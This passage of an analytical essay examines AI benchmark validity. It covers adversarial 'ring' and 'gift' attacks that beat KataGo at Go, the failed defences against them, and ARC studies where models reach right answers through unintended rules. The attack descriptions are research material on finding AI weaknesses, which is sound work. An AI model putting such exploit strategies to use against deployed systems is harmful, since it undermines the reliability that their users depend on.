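The last two figures are rough, since 36 wins in 50 games could reflect a true rate from about 58% to 84%. But 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move in all five.

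The attacker is a bad Go player. It played over 2,300 games against the public on the online server KGS and ended up ranked about 17 kyu, which is a novice's rank. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. No single Elo rating can describe such a player. Its 97.3% score against KataGo implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, which would be over 5,100 and far beyond any human player, but its losses to novices imply a rating thousands of points lower.

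### Other programs and a human attacker

The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then used the method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program playing on KGS at the time, a version of KataGo that someone else ran. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. Other players later used the method against several more programs. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* reports that Pelrine is one level below the top amateur rank, which puts him well above most Go players.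 *Humans Turn Go Tables On AI With Help Of Another AI* quotes him describing the method as "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult".

Pelrine's wins show that the attack is a general plan that a person can understand and adapt to another opponent, not an exact sequence of moves that confuses one network.

### Three attempts to fix it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training the program against the attack in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the resulting networks and tried two further defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

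Wu built positions with rings by hand and started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from them, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon beat the original attacker nearly every time. But when the researchers trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, the attacker began to win again, using rings of a slightly different shape.

They also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo lets the opponent capture two stones for no good reason. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. This is odd because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids.

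For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. The final KataGo beat the attackers from earlier rounds but lost most of its games to the last one at 4,096 visits. It also lost 81% of games at 512 visits to a fresh attacker that had taken less than 5% as much computation to train. The fresh attacker won only about 4% of games when KataGo searched more deeply, at 4,096 visits.

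The third defence was a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can combine information from distant points directly. They estimate that it played as well as the best humans at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals, but it also lost to a ring attack.

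| Defence | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Adapted ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
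| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder to find, and Tseng and colleagues think training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work. But such training may also make the program weaker. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost 66% of its games to the undefended version it started from, a drop of about 115 Elo points.

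No published test of the attack seems to cover networks newer than May 2024. The KataGo project has kept training and added a strong new network in April 2026, so nobody outside the project can assume that the weakness remains or that it is gone.

### Why does KataGo misjudge rings?

In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, Wu suspects that KataGo's network counts the same liberties several times when a group forms a ring. Each point on the board can pass information only to its neighbours at each layer, so the network could learn to count by adding each stone's own liberties to the total passed from further along the group. This works well for a straight line of stones, because the count stops at the end, but in a ring it can keep going round. If a ring of 20 stones has three liberties left and the count continues for 60 steps, it goes round three times and reaches nine liberties, so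 a group in serious danger looks safe.

*Natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard* points out that human programmers make the same mistake. To count correctly, a program has to remember which stones it has already visited, but leaving out this step is simpler. The omission rarely matters in ordinary games because large rings are very uncommon.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. They took positions with a ring and broke it by changing the colour of one stone, without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. The change also strongly affected a few parts of the network's 26th layer, and training against the attack altered the same parts. These results make it fairly clear that the ring itself causes the mistake, but they don't show that the network counts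 liberties twice.

The vision transformer complicates the explanation because it fails on rings even though it doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. It might still learn a similar rule, since the rule gives right answers in nearly all of its practice games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the real cause. A program that practises against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither player punishes the mistake.

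A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, had blamed convolutional networks but withdrew that explanation after the transformer result. The commenter now suspects that the newer attacks delay the disaster beyond what the network can foresee. This fits a finding by Wang and colleagues. In a sample of games, the decisive mistake came about 6.4 moves before the capture when KataGo used little search, and about 8.4 moves before when it used 10 million visits.

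### Did KataGo ever understand living groups?

One reading of these results is that KataGo never had the concept of a living group, only a good approximation of it, like the rule-of-thumb solver's approximation of addition. In the terms of Mancoridis and colleagues, KataGo's interpretation of "alive" differs from the correct one, and each misjudged ring is a potemkin.

The failed defences support this reading. A person who understands why the first ring was in danger will also see the danger in a longer ring, or in one with a different group inside, but KataGo had to learn these cases almost separately. Tseng and colleagues write that an amateur could stop the ring attacks virtually every time by capturing the small group inside before the attacker captures the ring.

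A more generous reading is that KataGo has the concept but also a rare gap, as people have illusions and blind spots. In 2006, Vladimir Kramnik, then world chess champion, overlooked a checkmate on the next move against the program Deep Fritz, and nobody concluded that he didn't understand checkmate. Changing a single stone to break a ring also often changed KataGo's evaluation sharply, which suggests that its trouble is with rings and not with life and death in general.

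But Kramnik's mistake was a slip, and an opponent couldn't have made him repeat it in 97 games out of 100. An illusion is a better comparison because it affects people reliably. Still, someone who knows that two lines only look different in length can measure them. KataGo's nearest equivalent to measuring is more search. This corrected some mistakes, but even a billion visits failed in all five lost positions that Wang and colleagues tried, probably because the search relies on the same faulty network to choose which moves to examine.

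KataGo's play so far makes it hard to choose between these readings, because both fit a program that is right about nearly all groups and wrong about large rings. But if KataGo has the concept with one gap, a good fix for some rings should work for all of them, and few unrelated failures should turn up. If it has only an approximation, each fix should work mainly on the cases it covered, and new kinds of failure should keep appearing. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes much the same choice, between "one or two bugs" that training could remove and a huge number of errors that nobody could ever finish fixing.

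The published results favour the first reading for rings, since fixes didn't carry over well from one ring to another. For Go as a whole, the results are more mixed. The gift attack was a new kind of failure, but it was much less effective against deeper search, and most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found were variations on the ring. If researchers found that KataGo does count liberties twice, and repairing that rule in the network stopped all the ring attacks, "one bug" would be a fair description.

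### What the Elo rating still shows

A third reading is that KataGo's Elo rating was sound and only the wider claim, that KataGo has mastered Go, was wrong. An Elo rating predicts results against the sort of opponents whose games produced it. Before the attack, KataGo's rating did this well, and it presumably still does against ordinary opponents. This reading is compatible with either of the other two because it doesn't depend on how the program works.

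Someone could test this reading by checking whether KataGo loses much more often than its rating predicts against players who don't know the attack. If it does, even the narrow claim is false. That seems unlikely, because enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues published the attack, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. The weakness also probably didn't distort the scores that Shin and colleagues gave professional moves using KataGo, since large rings hardly ever occur in professional games.

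Still, the group of "ordinary opponents" can change. Once people can read about the ring attack, some will try it, and a rating from before 2022 will overestimate KataGo's results against them. The BABEL essays caused the same problem for grading programs, which agreed with human graders until people had a reason to write nonsense.

How wrong the wider claim is depends on what "mastery" means. If it means beating all human players in normal games, KataGo has it. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard called *human-robust*. A system fails it if, at some point, a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently do much better without hindsight. KataGo clearly fails, because an ordinary amateur could take over just before it loses the ring and save the game.

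### How a rare flaw loses most games

A flaw can be almost invisible in a rating and still be disastrous. Suppose that a program scores 0.9 points per game against strong opponents, but has a flaw that makes it lose whenever a certain kind of position arises. Let $q$ be the share of games in which this happens and $s$ the program's average score in all other games. Its overall score is then

$$S = (1 - q)\,s.$$

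If the position arises in one ordinary game in 100,000, the program's score falls from 0.9 to 0.899991 and its rating drops by about 0.02 Elo points, which is too little for any tournament to measure. In 10,000 test games, the chance of seeing the flaw even once is under 10%. It would take about 300,000 games to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and by then the program would have lost about 30,000 other games for ordinary reasons.

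An opponent who knows about the flaw can make $q$ much larger. Suppose this opponent is so weak that the program wins every game in which the flaw doesn't appear:

| Opponent | Share of games with the flaw | Score in other games | Program's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player, unaware of the flaw | 0.001% | 0.9 | 0.899991 |
| Weak player who reaches it half the time | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
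| Weak player who usually reaches it | 95% | 1 | 0.05 |

The program is the same in every row. A weak player who can set up the position in only half of the games does as well as a player of the program's strength would.

Nobody has published how often large rings occur in ordinary play. If, for illustration, they occurred in one game in 100,000, about 570 would have come up in KataGo's 57 million practice games, and its opponent would usually have misjudged them too. Wu's hand-built positions, used in 0.08% of games, would have been 80 times as common. The attacker needed only about a million games to find the weakness and learn to exploit it.

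### Average accuracy and worst-case reliability

The same difference arises with benchmarks. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if a model handles case $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Its average accuracy, $A$, is the mean of $c(x)$ over the cases that come up in ordinary use. Its worst-case reliability is

$$W = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_x p_a(x)\,c(x),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attackers one is worried about and $p_a(x)$ is how often each case comes up when attacker $a$ influences the choice. A random sample of cases gives a good estimate of $A$ but may reveal almost nothing about $W$. If a case is a game and $c$ records a win, $W$ for the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits is no more than 2.7%.

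Whether average or worst-case performance matters depends on the claim. A Go student who uses KataGo to review her games can rely on its average performance, because she needs it to be right about the positions that she and her friends produce. A website that offered a cash prize for beating KataGo would need to know its worst-case performance.

The gap between ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack also appears outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a neural network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. The network was right about 96% of the time on ordinary data, but a program trained to mislead it succeeded in 91.2% of its attempts. After the network was trained further, the same program succeeded in 16.2% of its attempts, and the network's accuracy on ordinary data fell to about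 94.5%. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point.

To estimate the worst case, a tester has to search for failures instead of sampling at random. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), for instance, a model that predicts board-game moves faces an opponent that picks the legal move most likely to be followed by an illegal one from the model. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't require a trained opponent and searches directly for situations in which a game-playing program does badly.

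None of these methods requires the tester to know how the system works. Wang and colleagues found the ring attack before they had heard of KataGo's trouble with rings. Someone who thinks only results matter can therefore accept the whole case against KataGo, because every loss to the attacker is a bad result. But they must count opponents who look for weaknesses as part of the target domain. As with the essay graders, knowing the process could have saved work, because a ring is an obvious test for a program that counts liberties by walking along a group.

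A failed search for an attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a better attacker might have succeeded. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much computation it takes to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. Every successful attack puts an upper limit on that amount. Against the May 2024 version of KataGo, an attacker trained with about 9% as much computation as KataGo won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

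## What do the ARC puzzles show about right answers reached by unintended rules?

Researchers had to train an attacker to find KataGo's weakness, because KataGo produces no explanation of how it judges a group of stones. A language model can write out the rule behind its answer, so researchers can check whether that rule would work on other problems. Some have done this with ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019.

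### Why the examples don't settle the answer

Each ARC puzzle, or *task*, shows a few pairs of grids in which the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver has to work out the rule and use it to produce the matching grid for a new test grid. For example, if the highest and lowest shapes disappear in every pair, the solver should remove the highest and lowest shapes from the test grid. The answer counts only if every cell is right.

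Chollet designed the puzzles to require only what psychologists call *core knowledge*, such as a grasp of objects, number and basic geometry that people seem to have from early childhood. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) quotes his claim that ARC can measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence". Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned facts.

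"Humanlike" matters here because the pairs alone never determine the answer. Suppose that only the tallest shape survives in each pair, and that it also happens to be the leftmost one. "Keep the tallest shape" and "keep the leftmost shape" both fit, but they give different answers as soon as the tallest shape in a test grid is on the right. Let $D$ be the pairs and $P(f)$ how plausible a solver finds rule $f$ before seeing them. If $f$ fits every pair, its plausibility afterwards is

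$$P(f \mid D) = \frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g \text{ fits } D} P(g)}.$$

The example pairs eliminate the rules that don't fit, but they don't change how a solver ranks the rest. To do well at ARC, a solver therefore has to start with roughly the same preferences as the designers, who favour simple rules about objects. Block's Martians might reason as well as we do and still fail if they found rules about position more natural than rules about height.

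So human-likeness is part of what ARC is meant to measure, but only at Marr's computational level. A solver has to generalise from the examples as people would, but it can use any algorithm to do so. Someone who cares only about results can accept this, since an unintended rule fails on the test grid whenever its answer differs from the intended rule's. When both rules give the same answer, the score doesn't show which one the solver used.

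### Scores up to September 2026

For several years ARC was very hard for computers. In 2024 a competition offered $600,000 for a program that could solve 85% of a private set of tasks, and the best entry solved about 54%. Soon after, Chollet and his colleagues tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on a different set, where it solved 76% or 88%, depending on how much computation it used. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. The best models have since come close to a perfect score on these original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1.

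ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, and the difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

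The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning time did. With the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, well above its best score with the Standard harness. OpenAI had found something similar in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Press reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the two figures came from different harnesses.

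It is unclear which harness compares models with people more fairly. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same interface. But people playing the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to the human test in that respect. A low score with the Standard harness may partly reflect how well a model takes notes.

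With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It kept track of objects and plans in a dense shorthand that hardly anyone would write while playing. Players can discover some of their wrong rules during the games, because a lever they have misunderstood will soon do something they didn't expect. A static ARC puzzle gives no such feedback, so an unintended rule can go uncorrected and still produce a right answer. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra's scores show general intelligence.

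### Asking models for their rules

Beger and colleagues wanted to know what rules lay behind the high scores on static puzzles. They used ConceptARC, a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 problems. They asked o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for both the finished grid and a rule in words.

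In the text version, each grid is a table of numbers from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour. The image version shows the coloured grid. In some runs the models could also write and run Python programs. The results for people come from an earlier study in which they saw images.

| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
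| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

These scores are for medium reasoning effort. Some answers were marked wrong only because of their format. If Beger and colleagues had accepted correct grids in the wrong layout, Claude would have scored 72.5% instead of 60.2%.

They then sorted the rules into three classes. An *intended* rule uses the abstraction that the designers had in mind, an *unintended* rule fits all the example pairs another way, and an *incorrect* rule doesn't fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the highest and lowest shapes, and Claude gave this rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule also fitted the examples, but it was unintended because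 the numbers were arbitrary labels. It produced a wrong test grid. o3 proposed removing all the smallest shapes, which was incorrect because it did not fit the examples.

An unintended rule can also produce the correct grid. In another puzzle, the solver sees a row of colours and should return the one in the middle. Claude looked for the numbers, which stood for colours, that occurred least often and returned the second smallest, which happened to be the right colour. Even an incorrect rule will sometimes succeed. One puzzle had only two plausible answers, a line at the top or a line on the right, so a solver that misunderstood it would still be right about half the time.

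For the right grids in the text version with Python, the rules divided as follows:

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People (from images) | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's and Gemini's right grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's.

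### How different are people?

The comparison with people is weaker than these figures suggest. The confirmed share of intended rules is almost the same for people and o3, and higher for Claude. The difference in the share of unintended or incorrect rules depends on the 18.8% of people's rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these were unintended or incorrect, the share for people would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's. Nothing suggests that they all were, and if we leave them out, the share is about 9%. But the true gap between people and o3 could be anywhere from 1 to 20 percentage points.

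People also saw colours, so they had no colour numbers to exploit. Beger and colleagues accept that people might have used some of the same shortcuts if given tables of numbers. They reply that others had used high scores on the text version to claim that models reason with human-like abstractions, and that their own results undermine this inference. That is a good reply to those claims, but it doesn't show that a person given the same numbers would do better.

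Classifying the rules takes judgement too. Four annotators who independently classified 192 rules agreed on about 85% of them. The models' rules also varied from run to run. When Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 problems three times, the rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. So it would be a mistake to say that o3 uses one particular rule for a given puzzle.

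The rules the models stated matched their grids in over 90% of cases, including wrong grids, which makes the rules useful response-process evidence. The match doesn't prove that a model used the rule it stated, because it could have produced the grid some other way and then described it, just as people who think aloud may rationalise afterwards.

### Do unintended rules fail on new grids?

An unintended rule may be a shortcut or a general algorithm. The test grids offer a first check, since they weren't among the examples. From the percentages that Beger and colleagues published, one can calculate how often each class of rule came with a right test grid in the text version with Python:

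| Model | Intended rules | Unintended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 264 of 275 (96%) | 76 of 137 (55%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 210 of 221 (95%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 212 of 276 (77%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

Unintended rules failed much more often than intended ones. Part of the gap may exist because models fall back on unintended rules mainly for harder puzzles. But when a model uses an unintended rule, it gets nearly half of the new grids wrong. Someone who cares only about results could find this problem by setting more test grids, without ever asking for a rule.

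The unintended rules that gave right grids varied. In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude took the bottom shape to be the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This shortcut would have worked on all of that puzzle's test grids, but it would fail if the bottom shape were solid and the top one hollow.

Gemini's solution to a puzzle about inside and outside is harder to classify. Gemini checked whether a magenta cell touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues treat this as a proxy for the idea of containment, but an area that reaches the edge without crossing a wall is outside the wall, and a programmer might well define "outside" this way. Gemini's exact rule is flawed because it changes only cells that touch the black area, so it would leave the middle of a solid 3 × 3 magenta block unchanged. If that flaw were fixed, the rule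 would look much more like the remainder solver's way of adding than like a trick.

An unintended rule can therefore still be valid, and Beger and colleagues say they don't count such rules as wrong. A benchmark author who accepts any general algorithm would have to separate the rules that would work on new grids from those that wouldn't, but the three classes don't make this distinction.

Beger and colleagues ran another test of whether models depend on the colour numbers. They replaced the digits with symbols such as "&" and "@", which makes no difference to a rule about shapes. On the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. Beger and colleagues suspect that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits during training, but rows of punctuation might also be harder for a model to read. They describe the experiment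 as preliminary.

### Right rules and wrong grids

With images, the scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the problems but solved only 29.2%. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. In the text version with Python, o3 solved 75.6% of the problems but stated the intended rule for only about 57%. If the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model recognises the abstraction, o3's score overestimates this ability by about 18 points with text and underestimates it by about 11 with images.

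The models often misread the images, getting the size of the grid wrong, putting shapes slightly out of place or confusing colours. Even o3 made visual errors in about half of the cases that Beger and colleagues could assess. In a separate study, *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced about 80% of image-processing models' failures on ARC-style puzzles to perception. They also had models describe each image in words before looking for a rule, and concluded that perception explained most of the gap between people and models.

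Whether these failures count against a model depends on what is being claimed about it. They don't show that the model can't find abstract rules, but they matter to a customer who wants a robot to sort coloured parts, because the robot has to see the parts correctly as well as find the rule.

### Ten test grids for each puzzle

Lucky answers are hard to rule out when each puzzle has only a few test grids. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. They used it to make ConceptARC-100, which has 1,600 puzzles, each with three example pairs and ten test grids. Reviewers checked that each puzzle's rule was consistent and that a solver could infer it from the examples.

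They tested only models whose weights anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. These two figures rule out two simple explanations. If its successes were independent of one another, it would have solved all ten about 1% of the time, because

$$0.635^{10} \approx 0.011.$$

Success therefore clusters by puzzle, as one would expect if some rules are easier to find than others. The model solved some but not all of the ten grids in about 70% of the puzzles. If it had either fully mastered or entirely missed each rule, it would have solved all ten grids in 63.5% of the puzzles and none in the rest.

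Mondorf and colleagues conclude that models often fail to consistently apply the rules they infer. But each test grid was a separate query, so the model had to infer the rule again each time. It may have found the intended rule for one grid and a different rule for the next. This is plausible because the rules varied between repeated runs in Beger and colleagues' study. Careless errors would also lower the figure, since a solver that knew every rule but got one grid in ten wrong on average would complete only about 35% of the puzzles. Nobody has published human scores on ConceptARC-100, so we don't know how often people would get all ten grids right.

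Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the three example pairs of every puzzle, and it solved all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 pairs per puzzle, that share rose to 58.3%. Three pairs fit many possible rules, and a network without human preferences is unlikely to learn the intended one. Extra pairs rule out more of the alternatives, so those preferences matter less. But needing eight times as many examples is a serious weakness under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

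### What the model's internals group together

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded a model's internal activity just after it had read the examples, to see which puzzles it represented in similar ways. To score a label such as "recolouring", they compared one puzzle with that label to a second that shared the label and a third that didn't. The *separation probability* is how often the model's activity for the first puzzle is closer to its activity for the second than for the third, which would be 50% by chance.

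At the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where the operation mattered most, the results were:

| Puzzles share | Separation probability |
|---|---|
| The operation, such as recolouring or moving | 73.4% |
| The designers' concept, such as inside and outside | 64.5% |
| The layout of the grid | 62.5% |
| The way of selecting objects | 57.7% |

When the researchers compared puzzles with similar visual features, the grouping by operation fell only to 71.6%, so it doesn't seem to come just from how the grids look. So the model groups puzzles more by what happens to the shapes than by the concept the designers wanted to test, though the concept is clearly present too.

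It is too early to call this inhuman, because nobody has made the same measurement on people. A person asked to sort the puzzles might also put all the recolouring ones together. Many puzzles also fit two categories. For example, "recolour whatever is inside the box" involves both an operation and a concept. Mondorf and colleagues also caution that their evidence is correlational, so the model may not rely on these groupings to solve puzzles.

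### Using one rule in five ways

Another check is whether a model that has found a rule can do anything else with it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the idea of a potemkin to ARC. They tested five uses of each rule:

- *Definition*: write a program that carries out the rule.
- *Classification*: judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule, and get all five right.
- *Constrained generation*: make a new pair that follows the rule.
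- *Editing*: repair a pair that breaks the rule.
- *Inversion*: find a starting grid that the rule would turn into a given result.

Computer programs check all the answers, so the researchers don't need to interpret rules stated in words. On 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the five models solved between 63% and 89% of the ordinary test grids but passed all five checks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score, 63.4%, against 72.9% for MiniMax M2.5, but it passed all five checks on 38.6% of the puzzles, against 20.6% for MiniMax.

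Some of the drop comes from requiring success on all five checks at once. To see whether the variety of checks mattered, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed completely. Giving it all five checks once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when it was given a single kind of check five times, a real but modest difference. Repetition revealed more than variety did, since GPT-5.4 failed at least one of ten different versions of the checks on 15 of the 20 puzzles.

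On 50 new puzzles that no model could have seen in training, the models passed all five checks only 1% to 8% of the time. But these puzzles were also harder, and the models mostly ran at low reasoning effort. The researchers confirmed only that at least one colleague could solve each ordinary test grid, so we don't know how many people would pass all five checks. Requiring a correct program is also an odd way to test for a human-like skill, since most people who understand an ARC puzzle can't program.

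Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but failed another check, the program agreed with the failed answer only 21.1% of the time on the public puzzles. This low rate nearly follows from the definitions, because a correct program will usually disagree with a wrong answer. It is less informative than the fact that a model could write a correct program and then fail a simpler-looking check on the same puzzle.

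PotARCin scores only answers, so it doesn't require a human-like process. It widens the target domain from completing one grid to using the rule in several ways. This wider test is unnecessary for claiming that a model can complete ARC grids, but probably necessary for claiming that it has acquired the rule.

### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

Wrong answers can also indicate how a solver understood a puzzle. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) started with a correct program for each puzzle and had a language model propose small changes to it. They kept a changed program only if it produced exactly the wrong grid that a person or model had given. They found such programs for about half of the errors they studied. Each program shows a simple misreading that would explain the answer, though the solver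 may have been thinking of something else.

People and models both tended towards rules that were simpler than the right one, and both often chose the wrong feature, for example by recolouring the rightmost shape instead of the rarest. Rules that fitted every example but gave the wrong test grid, like Gemini's colour sorting, were rare among people. They accounted for 1.7% of the human errors that the method could reproduce and 6.7% of Qwen3.5-27B's, though the two figures come from partly different sets of puzzles. A weaker setting of another model also had a lower share than Qwen3.5-27B, at 3.0%, so the difference may partly reflect the solver's ability and not just whether it is human.

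However, people and models tended to make their mistakes on different puzzles. People's solve rates on each puzzle correlated with a model's at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. So a model may make a fairly human misreading on a puzzle that people find easy. This matters for the argument about keystone sets, which depends on a test catching whatever misreadings a model has. A puzzle that catches a misreading in people may miss it in a model that makes it only on other puzzles.

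### Letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet

A dispute over letter puzzles raises the same problem with simpler materials. Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in the 1980s as a simple setting for studying analogies. For example, if *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* change to? Most people say *i j k m*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. As in ARC, other rules fit, such as "replace the last letter with *e*", but people rarely choose them.

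In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved such puzzles about as well as people. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then changed the alphabet and showed solvers the new one in full. If *g* and *m* swap places, for example, the letter after *l* is *g*, so the answer becomes *i j k g*. These changes made little difference to people, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 did considerably worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability was less general than it had seemed, perhaps because the models relied on sequences common in ordinary text.

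Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles add a separate difficulty. A solver has to track each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, which involves counting, and language models of that time counted badly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it did about as well as people. On this view, the failures are a case of auxiliary oversight, since the models had grasped the analogy but couldn't carry it out.

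The reply is fairly persuasive, because the code can look up positions but can't decide which analogy to use. But Lewis and Mitchell reported that the models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet when asked directly, which is all that the example above requires. Trouble with counting better explains failures on puzzles that skip letters or involve several steps. Finding one's place in a list may also be part of the skill being tested. Providing the code is fair if the test is meant to measure whether a model sees the analogy, but not if it is meant to measure whether the model can solve the puzzle unaided, since then a failure counts whatever its cause.

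If each letter's position were printed beside it, a model whose only obstacle was counting should do as well with the shuffled alphabet as with the ordinary one. A model that still answered *i j k m* would probably be relying on the alphabet it had learned.

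## Does solving like a person make a model more reliable?

Someone who accepts any general algorithm might still prefer a model that solves problems as people do, because its method may be more likely to work on new cases. On the ARC puzzles, for example, unintended rules failed on new grids far more often than intended ones. The claim that human-like methods are more reliable is weaker than the claim that human-likeness is part of the skill, and researchers can test it. They have mostly tested it on image-recognition networks, by measuring how human-like the networks are and how well they handle unfamiliar pictures.

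### Cats with elephant skin

Most of these networks learn from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and networks pictures whose shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, the figure was 22.1%. Many researchers had assumed that the networks, like people, recognised objects mostly by shape.

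Texture is a good guide to the category of an ImageNet photograph. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five predictions for 70% of the photographs. Researchers then repainted the photographs in the style of random paintings, which keeps the shapes but scrambles the textures. The same kind of network scored only 10% on these, even after training on repainted photographs.

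Relying on texture works for ImageNet photographs but is a shortcut if the target domain also includes drawings. In a 2020 article on shortcut learning, Robert Geirhos and colleagues collected many similar cases, including networks that recognise cows on grass but not elsewhere.

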